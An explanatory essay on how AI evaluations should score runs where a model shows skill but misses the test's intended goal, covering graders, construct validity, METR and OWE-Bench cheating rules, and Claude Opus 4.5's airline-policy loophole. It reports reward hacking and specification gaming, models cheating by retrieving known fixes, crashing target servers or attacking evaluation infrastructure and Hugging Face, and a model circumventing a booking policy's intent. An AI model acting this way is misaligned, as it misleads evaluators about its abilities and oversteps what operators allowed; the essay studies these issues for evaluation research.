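# Whether strong performance counts as capability when an AI model misses the goal of a test

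## What a test score is meant to show, and how a strong run can miss the goal

Companies that build AI models, government institutes and independent testers use evaluations to find out what a model can do. An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model under fixed conditions in order to learn something about it, and a run is one attempt by a model at one task. Most runs are easy to read: the model fixes the bug or it doesn't. But models sometimes find a loophole in a test, take the answer from somewhere instead of working it out, or attack computer systems outside the task, and some of these runs take considerable skill. Evaluators disagree about whether to count that skill as capability, meaning what a model can do under suitable conditions. (The exact meaning is in dispute too.)

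### From a task to a score

In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as a set of tasks, each with defined inputs and a criterion for success. The model receives written instructions. If it works as an agent, acting step by step on a computer, it also receives tools and an environment to use them in. Software called the harness starts the runs, records every step in a transcript and adds up the results. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If a booking agent writes that it has reserved a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database.

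A grader then decides whether the run passes. It can be a program, another model or a person. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they reject good answers in unexpected forms. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

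Coding evaluations mostly use programs as graders. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used one, gives the model a real bug report from a Python project. A fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. In benchmarks of this type, the model never sees the tests, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) explains. The tests come from the change that originally fixed the bug, and developers wrote them to confirm that one fix.

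The score is usually the share of tasks a model passes, often over several runs per task because its output varies. How testers combine the runs greatly changes the score. A model that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³), and at least once in three tries about 98% of the time. A company that wants a reliable assistant for its customers needs the first figure, while the second is closer to measuring whether the model can do the task at all.

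Testers also have to choose prompts, tools and settings. Using these, and sometimes extra training, to get the best performance a model can give is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, warns that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a better one. The guidance also distinguishes evaluations of capability from evaluations of propensity, which is what a model tends to do when testers leave the choice to it.

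### From a score to a capability

A score is a fact about how a model did on some particular items. Getting from there to a claim about capability takes extra assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the inference as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement on a set of models F, A is the set of added assumptions and I is the conclusion. To conclude that a model would do equally well on fresh items of the same kind, one has to assume that the test items are independent of the model, are a random sample from one population and are numerous enough. To conclude that it would do well on other tests of the same skill, one needs evidence that scores hold up across such tests. To conclude something about the skill in general, one has to argue that the tasks capture what is essential to it, that the data cover its range, and that the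 scoring rule reflects success. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of such steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the conclusion may be wrong even though the others hold.

ImageNet, a benchmark on recognising what is in a photograph, shows how a strong score can miss the goal. Its scoring rule gives full marks if the official label is among a model's five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore score perfectly. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, although all five are plausible for a dog sitting in a street. The score can therefore misrepresent a model's skill even when the model hasn't cheated. How much this matters depends on what the score is used to claim.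 When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order, so the original scores ranked the models correctly but overstated how well each would do on new pictures.

Construct validity is the usual term for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, never to a benchmark in isolation. If that is right, the same run can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Much of the disagreement over skilled runs that miss the goal starts with this difference between claims.

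A shortcut is any route to a pass that the designers did not intend, whether or not they forbade it. Cheating is a shortcut that exploits a fault in the test or breaks the rules of the task, regardless of motive. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating in a similar way, by the gap between what a task should measure and how its makers built it. They found two kinds in the center's own records. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it produces something that scores well without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Contamination seems to break the independence between the model and the test items, while gaming seems to break the link between the scoring rule and success.

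Hamin and Edelman found passes due to cheating in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in 4.8% for an internal cyber-security test. For SWE-bench Verified, they found 0.1% (contamination) and 0.2% (gaming). All of these figures are lower bounds, and they now look out of date. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a June 2026 check by the software company Cursor. An auditing model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving it. The benchmarks differ and a model did the judging, so the results are not directly comparable, but the check suggests that shortcuts now account for most passes on some tests.

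### Stated goal, intended goal and grader

The stated goal of a task is what the instructions tell the model to achieve. The intended goal is what the designers wanted done, whether or not they wrote it down. In a well-made task, both goals match what the grader checks.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built a small coding task for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. The model gets a programming problem and must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, so a correct solution cannot pass them all. It has three attempts and sees the expected and actual results after each. It may withdraw without submitting code if it cannot solve the problem or notices a mistake.

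Suppose the problem is to return the largest number in a list, and the faulty test expects 4 for the list 3, 9, 4. The stated goal is to solve the problem and pass the tests, but no program can do both. The designers want the model to write a correct program or, because the test is faulty, to withdraw. The grader checks only whether the outputs match, so it fails a correct program and passes an incorrect one that has a special case for that list.

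Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count the special-cased program as specification gaming, which is meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward or a score. In the study, an action counts as specification gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier model tested did this at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, five of which involved no coding. But the researchers deliberately chose exploits that need little ability, so that weaker models could carry them out too. The rates are therefore evidence of how prone the models are to specification gaming, but not much evidence of how capable they are, and specification gaming in general need not take any special ability.

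The grader can also require something that isn't in the instructions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The user who filed the bug report wanted type hints to appear in a program's diagrams, but the tests call a helper function by a name that isn't in the report, so a model can produce exactly the behaviour the user requested and still fail.

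A test can also be less demanding than its goal. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes the development of a small game in which the player guesses a secret number. At one stage the program passed all 46 of its tests, but a version whose secret number never changed would have passed them too.

Anthropic mentions an odder case from METR, an independent evaluation group. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate (usually 50%), based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Several of METR's tasks told the model to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. As a result, models that followed the instructions received lower marks than models that ignored the stated goal.

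### The boat race

The classic case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that OpenAI trained on the game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a numerical reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of performance on racing games.

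The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

That number does reflect some skill, since keeping up the loop took timing. The loop also earned more points than completing the course normally would have, and the agent beat people on the only objective it was given. But the number would be badly misleading as a benchmark result for racing games, because anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than humans. Clark and Amodei treat the episode as a failure and trace it to a badly specified reward.

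The case is simpler in one respect than most current ones, because nobody gave the agent instructions in words. The points were its whole specification, so it had no stated goal to disregard. A language model is given a written task, and the grader can reward something other than what that task asks for.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) builds a version of this split into a suite of small test environments. Each has a reward that the agent sees and a second measure, hidden from the agent, of the behaviour the designers intended. The researchers call a problem one of specification if the two measures differ and one of robustness if they match. The boat race is a specification problem by this definition, since the learning itself went rather well.

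Three years later, DeepMind published *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which discusses the boat race and a handful of similar cases. The researchers had by then collected around 60 examples of such behaviour, and they describe two ways to view it. Someone testing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can achieve whatever objective it is given, so a loophole is "a good sign" because the agent has found a new way to do what the objective literally required. For someone who wants the intended result, the loophole is a problem. In their example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it simply flipped the block over.

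Flipping the block was easier than stacking it, so it's weak evidence of skill however it's interpreted. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a weaker algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. A tester who looks only at intended results could then rank the weaker algorithm first.

The article compares the flipped block with Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Designers anticipated neither result, but they welcomed only Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. That claim seems too strong at the ends of the spectrum, since nobody who asked for a stack would accept a flipped block, but it is harder to dispute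 for cases in the middle.

### Three patterns

Rogero describes how shortcuts have since progressed from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks. For scoring purposes, the cases fall into three patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Risk in taking the grade at face value |
|---|---|---|
| The grader passes a run that skipped the intended work | Hamin and Edelman found models that crashed a target server instead of exploiting the weakness under test | The pass overstates the skill that the test was for |
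| The grader fails a run that served the user by an unforeseen route | Anthropic reports a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding the customer a better solution | The fail understates how useful the model was |
| The run misses the goal but does something difficult on the way | Rogero cites the OpenAI models that attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their tests | The grade carries no trace of a skill that may matter more than the task |

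A single run can fit more than one row. The boat race belongs in the first row because the scoring rewarded an agent that skipped the race, and in the third because the loop in the lagoon took some skill.

Some evaluators score these runs as failures because the test was meant to find out whether the model would do the task, and the model did not do it. Others count the skill, since doing something difficult shows that the model can do it, whatever the testers intended. Still others blame the test, arguing that if the stated goal, the intended goal and what the grader rewards differ, a pass or a fail is weak evidence about the model.

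## The case for scoring an unmet goal as a failure

When a model passes a task by cheating, METR scores the pass as a failure, however much skill the cheating took. METR describes this as its standard method in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs and breaking rules, as opposed to solving the task within the expected constraints.

An evaluator can accept that a clever exploit shows skill and still have good reasons not to give the model credit for it.

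### Fixing success before the run

A pass rate of 60% means that a certain event happened in 60% of runs, and testers have to define that event before they read the runs. A tester who decides what counts as a success after reading a run will nearly always find something. Suppose a long run gives a model 20 opportunities to do something impressive that nobody asked for, and it does so with a probability of 5% each time. If the opportunities are independent, the probability that a run contains at least one such feat is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who counted any such feat as a success would pass the model on most runs, even if it never completed a task.

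These numbers are invented, but the problem gets worse as runs get longer. Each credit looks reasonable on its own, since the model did what it was credited for. But the resulting pass rate doesn't measure any particular ability, and almost no run could count against the model. Two testers with different tastes would also score the same transcripts differently.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now writes the criterion into some of its tasks, including CVE-Bench, a cyber-security test in which some models crashed the target server. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), the prompt now includes a warning that an attempt "will be judged a failure" if the model causes the required outcome without exploiting the vulnerability under test. If testers find an unexpected feat such as the crash interesting, they can build a separate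 test of that skill, with its own criterion and fresh runs, but on this view the feat isn't a result of the original test.

### The same rules for models and people

Most scores are used to compare models. *Background*, by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that loopholes effectively penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. If two models are equally good at a task and only one takes the shortcut, crediting the shortcut gives that model a higher score. For the same reason, NIST holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent.

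Comparisons with people depend even more on equal rules. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group hires skilled professionals for most tasks, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, and reads the time horizon off that curve.

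Suppose that professionals need eight hours for a task and a model passes in minutes by finding the expected answer. Counting the pass would credit the model with an eight-hour task, even though it skipped the work that took the professionals eight hours. If they had been allowed to do the same, the task might have been rated at ten minutes.

The professionals seem to have done the work. They had a financial incentive to score highly, yet METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports only one known instance of a person hacking a task the way models do. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR saw this on rare occasions. The human times therefore mostly reflect the intended task.

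Rules that apply equally to every model must also be clear and allow what a competent person would do, or the case for failing models that break them is weaker. An earlier CVE-Bench prompt told models not to look up additional details of the vulnerability. That wording was broad enough to cover downloading the software's source code, which human researchers often do, so CAISI now explicitly allows it. CAISI warns that overly restrictive rules can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting. If the rules are ambiguous, the score partly measures how readily each model exploits the ambiguity.

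### Working out what is wanted

People who delegate work rarely list every result they would object to. Someone who asks for a faster program expects it to be faster on their own data too, and a competent engineer knows this without being told. A test that ignored this kind of understanding would overstate how useful a model is.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, contains 26 long engineering tasks. Models have 4 to 18 hours per task to do things like speed up a database or design an aircraft. They can test their work on provided cases, but the score comes from hidden cases of the sort an engineer would expect from the task description. On the 21 tasks that allow a comparison, models scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones. (Without two tasks whose practice data deliberately came from a different setting, the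 gap was 12 points.) On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up an interpreter, the software that runs other programs, but it sped up the practice programs instead. About one in seven software attempts passed every check on the provided cases and then scored zero on the hidden ones.

A grader can fail these models without accusing them of cheating, because the software they delivered did not do what the task required. Giving them credit for the practice cases would have raised every model's score and misled anyone who planned to use the software.

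The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar worry about cheating. In its cyber-security evaluations, a model must hack a simulated system, within a set scope, to find a hidden string of characters. A model that gets the string by attacking the evaluation software has also hacked something, but not the system whose difficulty the test was built around. AISI warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that such runs can make an evaluation "overstate a model's actual capabilities", so its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results.

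The argument from understanding works best when a model has misjudged what the user wanted. If the model understood what the user wanted but took another route anyway, its failure isn't evidence of poor understanding. If competence were defined to include doing as asked, as most employers would define it, the score would measure both skill and propensity, and a reader couldn't separate the two.

### What OWE-Bench counts as an exploit

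OWE-Bench has unusually detailed rules for applying this view. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at every task, 2,912 in all. AI reviewers read every attempt, and Cole and colleagues checked each counted finding by hand. They count an exploit attempt only if the model acted to raise its score without doing the intended engineering and its commands make that purpose clear. They don't require the model to have stated its purpose, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they show, and such a rule would penalize those that show more.

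| What the model did | Counted as an exploit attempt? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Used an exploit that reached the graded work | Yes | Set to zero |
| Tried an exploit but reversed it, or the defences blocked it | Yes | None |
| Reused public methods or code | No, the rules allow it | None |
| Gamed an ambiguous specification, searched for the benchmark's solutions or falsely claimed success | No, but recorded separately | None |
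| Did something borderline, such as briefly editing a local build script (11 cases) | No, but listed in the published data | None |

Under these rules, 38 attempts (1.3%) contained an exploit attempt. Only eight had earned any reward, and setting their scores to zero changed no model's rank. The original scores are public, so readers who disagree with this decision can reverse it.

Two of the eight were attempts at a task that called for fast graphics-chip code. GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 had each kept working memory outside the permitted area, and Cole and colleagues did not measure how much this helped. Changing GLM-5.3's score to zero lowered its average across 208 attempts by 0.13 points, so the original score must have been about 27 out of 100, more than twice the model's average. Good engineering may have earned some of those points, but the zero doesn't show how many.

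### Borderline cases

Evaluators often have to decide what counts as cheating. In one of METR's tasks, models wrote code to read the answers to some programming problems, wrongly assuming that those answers existed and were available to them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because models might have learned the behaviour by hacking rewards in training, though it doubted that trying to read answers that aren't there is really cheating.

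The decision makes sense for counting how often models try to cheat, but less sense for scoring ability, since the attempt could not have produced a pass. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR changed a mark only if the cheating was unambiguous and made the run appear successful. Under that rule, an attempt to read answers that weren't there would presumably not change the mark.

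METR left another task out of its 2025 count. The instructions restricted models to a small set of operations, but models often used forbidden ones, and this often earned a very high score. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a better score or had forgotten it. A strict scorer could fail the runs either way, because the rule was in the instructions. Unlike forgetting the rule, though, deliberately ignoring it is not necessarily a weakness in ability.

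OWE-Bench also has a disputed case, in a task that asks for a program that turns unfamiliar technical drawings into three-dimensional models. In ten attempts, the submitted program returned stored copies of public examples, or pieces of them, chosen by the type of part. Cole and colleagues count these as exploit attempts but call them "the least clear-cut kind". Gemini 4 Argon has the most exploit attempts of any model (11) if these ten are included, but if they are excluded, Beam 1.0 has the most (9) and Kimi K3.1 has none.

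Such decisions weaken the argument that relies on defining success in advance. METR's definition depends on which constraints a model should have expected, and a reviewer who decides that after the run has some of the same freedom as a tester who gives credit afterwards. METR limits this freedom by having several people check the flagged runs before finalising any change to a score. Rules in the prompt limit it further, because the reviewer then only has to decide whether the model broke them.

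### How far a failure mark can understate ability

A failure mark records that the model did not do the work as intended, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have done it. AISI once ran a cyber-security evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. It would have failed whatever it did, so its failure is not evidence of whether it could solve a working version of the task.

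Some simple algebra shows how large the error can be. Say that a model passes a share *s* of its runs honestly and cheats its way to a pass in a further share *c*. Let *q* be the proportion of those cheated runs that it would have passed honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Its honest pass rate would then be:

s + qc

Marking the cheated runs as failures gives *s*, which is too low by *qc*, while counting them as passes gives *s + c*, which is too high by *(1 − q)c*. Testers can't observe *q* directly, but if they catch every cheat, they know *c*, and neither error can be larger than *c*.

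METR calculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon both ways to see whether its rule was unfair to the model. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with cheated runs counted as failures and 3 hours 50 minutes with them counted as successes. Both figures are well inside the 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and METR's conclusions were the same either way. Removing seven faulty tasks had almost as large an effect, raising the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, though METR notes that this check is biased upwards because it looked only at failed runs.

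Defenders of the rule can reply that a known, consistent understatement is easier to use than an unknown overstatement. This is a good reply when cheating is rare and testers catch nearly all of it. The reported score is then a minimum, because the model passed that many runs in the intended way, and a customer can rely on it without guessing what would have happened in the other runs. If testers count cheats as passes without identifying them, the customer can't tell how much of the score to discount.

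Scoring detected cheats as failures gives a lower bound on a model's ability only if testers catch enough of them. Suppose a model cheats on a share *c* of runs and could have passed a share *q* of those honestly. If testers catch a share *d* of the cheats, the reported score exceeds the honest pass rate by *(1 − d − q)c*. The score therefore still overstates the model's ability when testers catch 70% of cheats and the model could have passed 20% of the cheated runs honestly. In 2025, METR compared two ways of finding cheats on one set of runs, and both methods found only two of the five cases identified. AISI describes its counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds.

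Counting every cheated run as a failure understates capability by different amounts if models cheat at different rates. Suppose one model passes 60% of its runs honestly and cheats in 5%, while another passes 50% honestly and cheats in 30%. This strict rule ranks the first model higher. But if the second could have passed four-fifths of its cheated runs honestly, its true rate would be 74%, compared with at most 65% for the first. Frequent cheating can also make a single model's score almost uninformative. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours under the strict rule and over 270 hours if cheats counted as successes.

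The reply is weakest when an evaluation is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, because testers then need an upper limit. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR set out to put such a limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months. The strict score alone could not have supported that limit, which is why the higher figure of 3 hours 50 minutes mattered.

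## The case for counting the skill shown as capability

Evaluators who count the skill in a failed run as capability infer that the model can do what it did. People often make the same inference about each other. Someone who sees a stranger juggle five balls learns that the stranger can do it, even if the stranger had agreed to do something else.

### From one act to an ability

For a model, the inference has four steps:

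1. In this run, the model did X under conditions C.
2. It did not do X by luck, by repeating a memorised answer or with outside help.
3. A model that does X under C without luck, recall or help can do X under C.
4. So this model can do X under C.

The instructions come in only as part of C. They may have made the model more or less likely to attempt X, but they don't change the fact that it succeeded. The conclusion concerns X alone, so the task can keep its failing mark. (Whether a single success is enough for step 3 depends on what a capability is, and theories of capability differ on that.)

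A feat is also much stronger evidence about a model's skill than the absence of one. Suppose a model with a certain skill uses it unasked in one run out of five, while a model without the skill gets the same result by accident in one run out of a thousand. Seeing the feat once multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 0.2/0.001, or 200. A run without the feat multiplies them by 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8, which barely changes them. With rates like these, a tester who ignores the unasked feat because the model failed the task discards most of the evidence about that skill.

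### Surprises from digital evolution

Researchers in digital evolution made a similar argument well before language models were attacking servers. In their field, an algorithm generates a population of programs or robot designs, scores each one, copies the best with random changes and repeats this over many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the experimenters in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They complain that researchers usually treat such results as obstacles, fix the bug or refocus the experiment, and publish only what worked in the end. They think the surprises deserve study in their own right.

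In one account, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs, so they had an algorithm search in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground, which the researchers assumed was impossible. The algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations.

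In another account, researchers used the same kind of algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. But the algorithm found a way to hit the box with the gripper that forced the fingers apart and made them close firmly around it. The arm could then carry the box to many parts of the table, which defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper.

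Lehman and colleagues classed the gripper separately from the elbow walk, among cases where the algorithm exploited or exposed a fault. But the two cases seem equally good as evidence of what the machine could do, since each showed that a movement the experimenters had thought impossible was possible. If they had discarded the gripper result because the arm wasn't supposed to grasp anything, they would have gone on wrongly believing that it couldn't.

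However, not every exploit earns credit under this argument. In one test of automatic program repair, an algorithm had to fix a faulty sorting program, but the tests checked only whether the output was in order. The algorithm made the program return an empty list, which passed the check. This shows that the algorithm could make a program return an empty list, but not whether it could fix the sorting.

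Lehman and colleagues picked the best of 90 submissions, so their collection can't show how common impressive surprises are either. That would take many cases, though one good case is enough to show that such surprises are possible.

### Luck, recall and reliability

Step 2 is hard to establish from a single transcript, and even when it holds, one success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed again. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one run rules out only success rates below 5%, because a model with a rate that low would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in that run.

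The run is even weaker evidence against a low success rate if a tester picked it from a hundred runs because it looked impressive. A model with a success rate of 0.05% would produce at least one success in a hundred runs about 5% of the time. The same selection problem makes pass rates unreliable when testers give credit after the fact, and testers can again fix it with fresh runs.

A model's reliability can vary a lot even among tasks it can sometimes do. On the airline tasks of *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 46% of the time on a single try, but succeeded four times in a row only 22.5% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 4.5% (0.46⁴). The model was evidently dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and one good run isn't enough to tell which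 kind a task is.

Recall is a different problem, because a memorised answer can look just like one the model worked out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it wrote 237, the correct answer to the question. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and found rephrased AIME questions and official solutions in the training data.

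The model's working was close. Without a needless subtraction of 1 near the end, its fraction would have simplified to 109/128, and 109 + 128 is 237. But the model didn't correct that mistake, so the run is evidence that it could recall the answer and only weak evidence that it could solve the problem.

### The basic economy ticket

Anthropic made this argument about its own model when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its example came from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench made by Sierra, which builds AI agents for customer service. In the test, a second model plays the customer, and the model being tested has tools for changing reservations and must follow a written policy.

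Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a scenario in which a distressed customer wants to change a flight but has a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark's designers expected the model to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy also let passengers on any ticket change cabin if they kept the same flights. It worked out that it could first upgrade the customer to a higher cabin and then move the flights by two days, which the policy allowed for the new ticket. The model wrote in its reasoning that this would cost more and was a legitimate path within the policy.

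The run failed. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that to pass an airline task, a model must give the customer the essential information and leave the database in the right state. *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports that the scorer requires an exact match with a target database. The expected refusal would have left the reservation unchanged, so any run that changed it would fail, whether the model had found a permitted route or ignored the policy.

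Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produces instead of the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. That advice wouldn't have helped here, because the grader already checked the outcome, and the expected outcome was no change.

The model failed the test because it took this route, so it wasn't cheating on it. At most, it gamed the airline's policy. The skill credited here (X in the argument) is finding a sequence of permitted actions that gets a customer something the policy appears to forbid.

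The model probably didn't find the loophole by luck, since it set out the plan in its reasoning. Anthropic also saw this kind of behaviour in several versions of the model saved during training. In some runs the model used a second loophole, cancelling the reservation and making a new one on the grounds that this didn't count as a modification. The model probably wasn't recalling the benchmark's official answers either, because those would have led it to refuse.

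The test conditions limit this claim, though. Anthropic added prompt instructions to address the model's known failure modes, and another Claude model played the customer. Both loopholes came from a single airline policy. The runs are good evidence that the model could find ways around that policy, but weaker evidence that it could do the same with an insurance contract or a tax code.

### Anthropic's two accounts

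In its announcement, Anthropic called the model's solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and used it as an example of a model outpacing its benchmarks. It said the run had "technically" failed because nobody had anticipated this way of helping the customer. But it added that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

The system card, which Anthropic published at the same time, is less flattering than the announcement. It describes the model as exploiting loopholes against the apparent intent of the policy and reaching an outcome the policy existed to prevent. It also mentions, as the announcement does not, that the model could move the customer back down to a lower cabin after changing the flights. That makes the upgrade look more like a way around the rule than the purchase of a better ticket.

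The two accounts agree about the skill the model showed. The system card credits it with sophisticated multi-step reasoning and close reading of the policy. The accounts differ over whether the result was good, but that doesn't affect what we can infer about the model's ability from what it did.

Anthropic then reworded the policy to make clear that it ruled out every path to a modification, including indirect ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic gives no figures for this check, but it is useful evidence about what the failing marks meant. The model could evidently follow the stricter rule once the policy spelled it out, and it had not lost the skill of finding loopholes just because it stopped using them. The same abilities that led to a fail under the original wording would presumably have led to a pass under the new one.

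Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults. The system card's main table of τ²-bench results gives these scores:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | +14.9 |

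On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5 (a footnote elsewhere in the system card puts its score at 67.9%), but on the corrected ones it was about 10 points ahead. Not all of that lead can be attributed to loopholes, because the corrections also covered other problems. Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, and Anthropic describes the loophole behaviour only for Opus 4.5.

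Still, the original scoring can favour a less perceptive model, a danger Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out. A model that overlooks the clause about changing cabins will refuse the customer and pass, and so will a model that sees the loophole but respects the airline's intent.

### What the airline wanted

The obvious objection is that an airline selling cheap tickets that can't be changed presumably doesn't want its own agent to explain how to change them. Customer service includes applying the company's terms, even those customers dislike. From the airline's point of view, the model did the job badly, and its ingenuity made things worse.

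Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of the system card. He thinks the model behaved well, and calls what it did "munchkining rather than reward hacking". (In gaming slang, a munchkin is a player who uses the written rules to gain every possible advantage.) He would expect a human agent who noticed the route to offer it, or at least to go along if the customer raised it, and human agents have done this for him. He says the model should obey the spirit of the rules if the airline told it to, and that otherwise the airline should fix the rule.

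Other models' answers were less generous to the customer. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.5's answer treated the decision as difficult but leaned towards helping, while the answers from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline, Gemini's most insistently.

Mowshowitz claims that the model's behaviour was acceptable, which the argument from skill does not require. His evidence about human agents is his own experience, so an airline could reasonably disagree. But even if the airline is right, the model still found the route. An airline that dislikes the result has a particular reason to want to know that its agent can do this, because the next gap the agent finds in the policy may cost the airline more.

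### A developer judging its own failures

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in treating a failed task as a sign of progress. A company can pick out its own model's clever failures and leave its competitors' failures as they are, which makes the comparison unfair even if every case it picks is sound. The corrected airline scores in the system card cover only Claude models, and the newest model gained the most from the corrections.

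The narrow claim requires little trust in Anthropic's judgement, because the company published the relevant line of the policy and part of the model's reasoning, so readers can check that the two steps follow from the wording. Outsiders can't check how often the model took such a route, how often it botched the attempt, or how many less impressive failures Anthropic read before choosing this one. The published example can therefore support the claim that the model is able to find such a route, but not that it does so reliably or better than a competitor's model.

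*SABER* (2025), an audit of the original τ-bench, also found fault with the airline tasks, reporting contradictory booking policies in them. Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models, even though its corrected version made Opus 4.5 look much better.

Sierra has since released *𝜏³-Bench*, which corrects some of the expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks and clears up ambiguities. Sierra credits an audit by Amazon for many of the fixes and says that several came from Anthropic. But its announcement doesn't discuss the Opus 4.5 case, and Sierra could accept a clearer policy while still thinking the old failing mark was fair, so the release doesn't settle whether Sierra now regards the model's route as a good answer.

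### Finding loopholes and following policies

A more technical objection is that the model showed the wrong skill. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes benchmarks of this kind as assessing the behaviour that a policy requires. Finding a way around the policy is a different skill, just as an accountant who is very good at tax avoidance might make a poor tax inspector.

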